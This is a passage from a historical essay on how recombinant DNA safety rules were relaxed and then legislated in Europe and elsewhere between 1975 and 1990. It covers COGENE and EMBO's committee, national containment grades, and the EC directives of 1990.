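The familiar argument for further relaxation was that the hazards now looked much smaller than they had in 1974. Donna Haber, of the British technicians' and managers' union ASTMS, was one of the few people at Wye who disagreed. She feared that scientists would dismantle the guidelines too hastily, and accused them of overreacting to the rules just as they had accused the public of overreacting to the hazards. She pointed out that research had "gone on and gone on very well" under the rules.

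If research was flourishing under the guidelines, as Haber argued, there was less urgency about removing them. But they could still be unnecessary, and her argument did not show that the remaining precautions protected anyone.

The scientists best known for disputing the safety claims were absent, so nobody tested those claims very hard. The prevailing view at Wye, that the risks were negligible, "went through on the nod", according to *Nature*. The conference is therefore better evidence of what most of these scientists already believed than of how well that belief stood up to criticism.

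Edward Yoxen, a historian of science, later described COGENE as "a pressure group for minimal regulation". Russell also thinks COGENE tended to protect scientists' interests, though he concedes that this is a subjective judgement. The description fits Wye better than it fits Whelan's testimony two years earlier, when he asked for more international regulation.

### Did COGENE help to lower containment?

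In its report for 1989–1991, COGENE states that the guidelines report and the Wye conference "played an important role in downgrading the excessively stringent containment conditions". COGENE was assessing its own work for readers whose approval mattered. Bernardi, by then the committee's chairman, sent the report to Maxine Singer with a note hoping that she would find it satisfactory (Bernardi 1992). Singer and Hans Georg Zachau were on the board that reviewed COGENE's work. Both had attended the Heidelberg meeting that proposed the committee, and Zachau had seconded the motion.

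The dates contradict COGENE's claim, at least for the largest change. The NIH issued its main relaxation in December 1978, before the earliest date for the guidelines report and about three months before the Wye meeting, so neither could have caused it. Skalka's account of the Falmouth workshop could have contributed, since it came out in time and people cited it, but COGENE does not mention it in making the claim. The NIH would also have learned the workshop's result without COGENE, because it had helped to organise the workshop and had Gorbach's letter.

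Some decisions were still open at the time of the Wye meeting in April 1979. The NIH loosened its guidelines again from January 1980, and some of its staff and advisers had been at Wye. EMBO's committee called for radical simplification in February 1980, and Tooze and Murray sat on both that committee and COGENE. National authorities elsewhere were still deciding how far to follow the United States, and a survey of different countries' rules would have been useful to them.

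In December 1978 the European Commission had sent governments a draft directive that would have bound all member states of the European Community. It would have required researchers to notify a national authority of all recombinant DNA work and to get permission for everything outside the low-risk category. The Commission, which had a participant at Wye, gave up the directive in favour of a non-binding recommendation, which it submitted in August 1980. The Wye meeting may also have helped the directive's opponents, but Britain, France and Denmark had objections of their own, and British industry was already complaining that the draft was out of date.

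COGENE names no rule that changed because of its survey or conference. Russell judges that its working groups had their impact relatively late in the debate. Their most likely effect was to give officials outside the United States more confidence to continue relaxing the rules.

### Courses in developing countries

Training became COGENE's steadiest work, although Murray's working group had at first concluded that existing courses were adequate and COGENE could add little. In March 1979 Tooze suggested courses for countries or regions with a clear need. COGENE ran one in São Paulo late that year, but too few people took part. The committee planned another in India for 1981.

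COGENE reported that its later courses went better. It held them in Nairobi (1985), Rio de Janeiro (1986), Cairo (1987), Ho Chi Minh City (1988), Harare (1989), Bangkok (1990) and Fez (1991), often with the International Biosciences Network and other scientific bodies. Lecture courses usually had 40 to 60 participants, with fewer than half from the host country. Laboratory courses took 12 to 20, with no more than a quarter local, so that each course served a region. The Fez course was the first in French, at the local organisers' request.

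The practical teaching in COGENE's courses concentrated on non-radioactive DNA probes, which suited laboratories with little money. Biologists find a particular gene with a probe, a short piece of matching DNA with a label that shows where it has stuck. The usual label was radioactive phosphorus, which was expensive and lost half its radioactivity in about two weeks, so a slow delivery could ruin it. Participants learned to use labels such as biotin, a vitamin that they could detect chemically. By the early 1990s the best non-radioactive probes were as sensitive as radioactive ones.

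COGENE describes the effect of the courses on molecular genetics in the host countries as "really dramatic", but does not say how many participants went on to use the methods. A laboratory class of twenty a year is small. The choice of technique was still sensible, because people could keep using it after the instructors left. The committee itself had become less international in one respect. It had an Indian member in 1977, but every member it listed for 1989–1991 worked in the United States, Western Europe or the Soviet Union.

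### Environmental release and genomes

Containment rules were of little use for organisms that people meant to release. A congressman had raised this with Whelan at the 1977 hearing, citing bacteria that could eat spilled oil. Whelan thought suitable tests existed but would take a long time, and that nobody should release such organisms before "an exceedingly thorough examination".

COGENE took up the subject in 1987, when it and ICSU's Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment held a workshop on releasing genetically designed organisms. The participants issued a statement that, according to COGENE, was widely accepted. The partnership made sense because knowing whether a laboratory strain survives in the human gut is little help in predicting how an organism designed to live outdoors will affect other species.

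By 1990 COGENE was spending much of its time on genome research, the effort to map and read an organism's entire DNA. Its symposium on the human genome, at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris that January, drew about 300 people, including six Nobel laureates. A year later COGENE held a round table in Miami on genetic diseases and gene therapy, and planned to take up the legal, ethical and social problems of genome research next.

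## How far national rules converged, 1975–1990

Governments were free to ignore EMBO's committee and COGENE, but by the early 1980s the main industrial countries required similar laboratory precautions. They differed more over which laboratories had to follow the rules, and from 1986 some European governments passed the kind of special laws that EMBO had opposed.

### Similar grades, different coverage

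In *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984), the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which did research for Congress, compared American rules with those of Britain, France, West Germany, Switzerland and Japan. It wanted to know whether regulation gave any country a commercial advantage. All six countries used four grades of physical containment, and most research was done at the lowest. All except Britain used the NIH's approach to estimating risk, which considered the source of the DNA and the danger posed by the host and vector. OTA attributed the similarity to the role scientists from many countries had played in developing the rules, and to most governments' willingness to follow the United States.

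The grades did not match exactly. Britain, for example, required a continuous flow of air into the laboratory from the second grade, while the other countries required it only from the third. Japan limited the choice of host organisms so tightly that OTA thought some commercially promising research might not go ahead.

Approval usually depended on risk. American researchers needed permission from both the NIH and a local safety committee for the most hazardous work, but only from the local committee at the next level down. Many low-risk experiments were exempt. In Britain, researchers had to give advance notice of work in the second category but did not need approval. For the top two categories, GMAG, the national advisory board, had to have a chance to advise, and government inspectors checked the facilities.

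The best single source for other countries and later dates is Thorley's *A Survey of Biotechnology Regulations Applied to Contained Use*, compiled for the UN's industrial development agency in about 1992. "Contained use" means work inside a laboratory or factory, as opposed to releasing organisms outdoors.

| Country | Containment | Who approved or advised | Legal force | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
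| France | Four grades | National control commission | Guidelines; from 1986 a general law on industrial installations also covered sites using genetically modified organisms | Guidelines formally covered only government-funded research; officials considered large-scale work case by case |
| West Germany, before 1990 | Four grades | Central Commission for Biological Safety, from 1978 | Guidelines | All research, with no specific rule for large-scale work |
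| Switzerland | Four grades | No special approval needed for scaling up | Guidelines | All research |
| Japan, about 1983 | Four grades and a narrow choice of hosts | Government permission for volumes above 20 litres | Guidelines | Formally only government-funded research, but companies sought permission for large-scale work |
| Denmark, from 1986 | Research only in officially classified laboratories | Environment ministry, for production and release | Statute | Research and production |
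| Canada | Guidelines of 1977, relaxed in 1979 and 1980 | Medical Research Council wrote the guidelines | Guidelines for laboratories; statutes for products | Laboratory guidelines did not cover large-scale production |
| Australia, 1989 | Three categories of hazard | Local committees, with advice from a national committee on the riskiest work | Guidelines | Separate guidelines for large-scale work |

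The rules varied most for industry. Companies had to grow bacteria in large volumes to make products for sale. By 1983 an American company needed only a local committee's review for large-scale work, while a Japanese company needed government permission, which only six had obtained. Japan was about to drop this requirement.

Private laboratories in France, Japan and the United States could in principle ignore the research guidelines. The US Office of Technology Assessment doubted that this freedom gave them any advantage, because companies thought compliance was in their interest and nobody had publicised a breach. But it warned that foreign officials had wide discretion in enforcement, so practice might differ greatly from the written rules.

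Some countries fit the pattern less well, or there is less evidence about them. The Dutch guidelines were strict enough to worry EMBO's committee, which singled them out in February 1980. The committee had advised Sweden's national committee in November 1977. Italy planned no national committee in 1975, and was later among the governments to which the European Community addressed its own rules.

Thorley describes guidelines from Soviet Byelorussia, now Belarus, that classified micro-organisms by their danger to workers and the public, following requirements from the Soviet health ministry. Laboratories were to use genetically engineered organisms only under conditions that prevented uncontrolled multiplication. These rules resemble the Western idea of matching precautions to hazards, but such general principles are weak evidence of what laboratories did.

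### Cloning a mouse's DNA

The 1976 NIH guidelines required a biologist cloning fragments of a mouse's entire DNA in *E. coli* K12 to use a P3 laboratory and an EK2 system, meaning a specially weakened host and vector. For most DNA from humans and other primates, they required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, and no EK3 system existed yet.

From January 1980 the NIH allowed researchers to clone DNA in E. coli K12 at P1, the containment level for work on an ordinary open bench. Less than four years earlier, cloning mouse DNA in K12 had required a restricted laboratory with inward airflow.

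In Britain the requirements depended on GMAG's assessment of each experiment, so they could be higher or lower than American ones. By about 1983 Britain classified the production of insulin and interferon, two human proteins that companies made in bacteria, at a lower level than the United States did.

Other countries moved toward the American rules at different speeds. France started early, in 1977. According to Cassata and de Chadarevian, EMBO's committee supported further relaxation in France and Switzerland to match the latest NIH guidelines.

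### Access, expression and damage

By December 1978 GMAG had proposed replacing its original categories with a method that Sydney Brenner had devised. The method broke an accident down into three steps and estimated the probability of each:

- *Access* was the chance that the modified organism or its DNA would enter a person's body and reach cells that it could affect.
- *Expression* was the chance that the foreign gene would then work and produce its protein.
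- *Damage* was the chance that the protein would cause harm.

Multiplying the three probabilities gave an estimate of the overall risk, which determined the containment required. In a hypothetical case where each step had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the overall risk would be one in a billion. If the biologist then altered the gene so that the bacterium was certain to produce the protein, the probability of expression would rise to one and the overall risk to one in a million. The American classification was based on the source of the DNA and the type of host and vector, so it could give both experiments the same grade.

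This was a more logical way to think about hazards, since a harmless protein does not become dangerous just because its gene came from a mammal. But the numbers were hard to estimate, and if each of the three estimates was ten times too low, their product would be a thousand times too low.

EMBO's committee still wanted European rules to match those of the NIH, and it advised other countries not to adopt the British scheme. The scheme could produce a different result from the American table for the same experiment, and each country using it would have needed experts to make the estimates. Some British results were more lenient, so the committee seems to have valued consistency with the United States above having the loosest possible rules.

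The committee's own records had stopped listing Brenner as a member in May 1977.

### The Community settles for notification

The European Commission replaced its 1978 draft directive with a *Draft Council Recommendation concerning the registration of recombinant DNA work*, dated 28 July 1980. Member states would ask laboratories to notify an authority before starting work, but the new draft dropped the requirement to wait for the authority's consent to riskier experiments.

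The Commission gave three reasons for its retreat. Experiments in the United States and Europe had not confirmed certain suspected risks. Despite a great deal of work worldwide, there had been no known case of contamination or accidental infection. European researchers had also promptly followed the precautions that their national committees proposed.

It argued that detailed legislation would mainly slow research and make it harder to update safety measures as knowledge improved. It also reported that national classifications and precautions did not "radically differ" and were becoming more uniform. OTA's later comparison broadly supports this for Britain, France and West Germany, though the strict Dutch guidelines were an exception. However, countries with similar precautions did not necessarily cover industry to the same extent.

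The lack of known accidents was weaker evidence of safety than the Commission suggested. The Commission wanted notification partly so that authorities could trace contamination to its source, which implies that they could not always do so. It also acknowledged that nobody had been able to test the long-term effects on micro-organisms carrying foreign DNA. These organisms might escape, adapt and establish themselves, though the Commission considered this unlikely.

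Under the draft, a laboratory would submit the parts of its protocol needed to judge safety, a list of precautions, and details of its staff's training. Only authorised national experts could consult these files, because companies and researchers wanted to protect their secrets. The experts would meet at least once a year, and the Commission could return to a directive if something unexpected happened.

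The European Commission had consulted EMBO, the European Science Foundation and national experts in medical research. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted the recommendation in June 1982. The final version was slightly looser again because it let laboratories begin some types of work before giving notice.

### Denmark and West Germany choose legislation

In 1986 national experts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich industrial countries, went further than the Community had. Their report found "no scientific basis for specific legislation" on the use of recombinant DNA organisms. On this view, regulators should ask whether an organism is poisonous, infectious or ecologically disruptive, whatever method produced it. This approach is called *product-based* regulation, as opposed to *process-based* regulation, which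 applies because an organism was genetically modified.

Canada moved closer to the product-based approach. In 1989 its Medical Research Council widened the recombinant DNA guidelines to cover infectious agents in general. Existing laws on drugs, pesticides and other products covered most commercial uses.

In June 1986, by contrast, Denmark's parliament passed the Environment and Gene Technology Act, which Thorley calls the first new national law specifically for biotechnology. Companies needed permission before using modified organisms in production. The Act prohibited deliberate release, although the environment minister could approve it in special cases.

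It was meant to stop anyone from releasing a modified organism before officials had evaluated the risks. That aim is reasonable for an organism that could multiply outdoors and be impossible to recall, but it is a weaker reason to treat every contained experiment as a special case. In 1989 parliament loosened the rules for large-scale work, letting companies start work with the lowest-risk organisms once they had notified the authority. Complaints would also no longer delay permits for low-risk organisms.

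West Germany took longer. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (Brandt, 2025) describes how experts and officials negotiated the country's first guidelines largely behind closed doors between 1975 and 1978. The research minister then tried to introduce a federal law, but resistance led by the Max Planck Society and the German Research Foundation, two of the country's main research organisations, defeated it in 1980. EMBO's committee had also advised against special legislation in West Germany and Denmark.

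By then the German argument had spread beyond laboratory accidents. In 1978 the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in Britain, which made the manipulation of human embryos seem much closer. Churches, trade unions, feminists, environmentalists and opponents of nuclear power joined the debate. Some critics worried about modified organisms escaping or companies controlling research. Others feared the artificial creation of human beings, which German writers had linked to Nazi eugenics since the 1960s.

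Many molecular biologists thought their work on microbes was being confused with cloning and embryo research. Peter Starlinger, a geneticist at Cologne who also campaigned against nuclear weapons, said in 1979 that people should separate risks that could be clearly stated and tested from "science fiction-like" ones. He and his colleagues presented recombinant DNA as a continuation of industry's long use of microbes, and compared joining genes in the laboratory with natural processes.

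Critics replied, in effect, that scientists were deciding which questions counted as rational. Evidence that a particular experiment with K12 was safe could not settle who should control the technology or whether anyone should alter human embryos. Brandt argues that the two sides understood risk differently, which helps explain why reassuring experiments did not end the dispute. She also points out that scientists had encouraged some of these fears. In the 1960s prominent American geneticists had publicly discussed cloning and redesigning people, and by the late 1970s molecular biologists were dismissing the same ideas as fantasy.

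In 1984 the West German parliament set up a commission of experts and politicians from all its parties. The commission spent more than two years examining the opportunities and risks of gene technology. The lower house passed the Gene Technology Law on 29 March 1990. Its stated purpose was to protect people, animals, plants, the wider environment and property.

The law required permits for new research installations at the top three of its four safety levels. Commercial installations at those levels also needed a hearing. Operators could face fines or imprisonment. An advisory commission would include ten scientists and safety specialists, along with members from trade unions, occupational safety, business, ecology and research funding. This gave other groups a part in the decisions, as Britain's GMAG had done. But most of the law's requirements for contained work concerned the safety of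 particular installations, so it could not resolve the larger objections to genetic engineering.

### The directives of 1990

The Community adopted two directives in April 1990. Directive 90/219 covered the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, and directive 90/220 covered the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms. Unlike the 1982 recommendation, both were binding, and member states had to write them into national law.

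Thorley sets out how directive 90/219 worked. It put organisms that met certain safety criteria in Group I and all others in Group II. It also separated small-scale, non-commercial work, with ten litres as an example of "small", from everything else. A laboratory had to notify the authority before using its premises for modified organisms for the first time. It could normally begin with Group I organisms after 90 days, but needed consent for Group II. Later work followed these rules:

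| | Small-scale, non-commercial work | Larger or commercial work |
|---|---|---|
| Group I | Keep records | Notify, then normally start after 60 days |
| Group II | Notify, then normally start after 60 days | Wait for official consent |

The argument for such a system was precaution, especially about harm to the environment, and its legal basis was a treaty article on environmental protection. The Commission had already acknowledged in 1980 that the long-term effects were unknown, but it thought then that an inventory was enough. By 1990 the Community required authorities to check some of the work before it started.

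The directive broke less with earlier practice than one might expect from the argument over process and product. An organism came under the rules because it was genetically modified, but its properties then helped determine the precautions. The criteria for Group I came from the OECD, and the containment measures for Group II corresponded to an appendix of the OECD's recommendations. Denmark also used the OECD's technical advice. These governments accepted much of the experts' guidance on handling organisms safely but rejected their conclusion that no special law was necessary.

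### EMBO's appeal to governments and Parliament

EMBO's allies were quite late in trying to stop the process-based laws. Werner Franke, a Heidelberg cell biologist, was secretary general of the EMBC, the intergovernmental body that funded EMBO. In July 1988 he asked its national delegations to report on their rules, as he thought it would be "very unfortunate" if member states adopted different legislation. The delegates confirmed that their countries' rules differed, but decided that the EMBC had no authority to discuss the matter, because government representatives could not comment on one another's laws. Some also feared that an intervention would look like support for legislation.

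Lennart Philipson, by then director of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, suggested that the delegates ask EMBO's recombinant DNA committee or its council for an opinion. In October the council issued a statement calling for harmonised European rules based on products. The delegates welcomed it in December but were pessimistic. Franke told them that scientists had acted too late and had too little influence on legislators.

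On 16 May 1989 Philipson and Max Birnstiel, who chaired EMBO's council, sent the statement to members of the European Parliament. They invited Parliament to ask EMBO's committee, which EMBO had suspended nine years earlier, for help in evaluating the proposed legislation.

In November Franke resigned, complaining that the West German research ministry had not even passed the statement to the relevant parliamentary committees. He compared the state's treatment of molecular biologists to the persecution of Galileo and to Lysenko's campaign against genetics in the Soviet Union. The comparison was a considerable exaggeration, since German politicians were proposing permits and safety rules, not forbidding a scientific theory. Five days later the German delegation apologised, blaming an office mistake, and Franke withdrew his resignation.

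The directives passed the following April. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe the directives' approach as the exact opposite of what EMBO's council had recommended. EMBO failed because by 1989 it was asking governments to abandon laws they had nearly finished, whereas in the 1970s it had given them technical advice while they were still working out what to do. Its evidence on laboratory safety also could not address the environmental and ethical objections that had helped to produce those laws.

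EMBO's council disbanded the committee in September 1995, noting that it had been inactive for years. In 2009 the European Union replaced directive 90/219 with directive 2009/41/EC. The new directive sorts contained work with genetically modified micro-organisms into four risk classes and requires official consent before work in the two highest begins.
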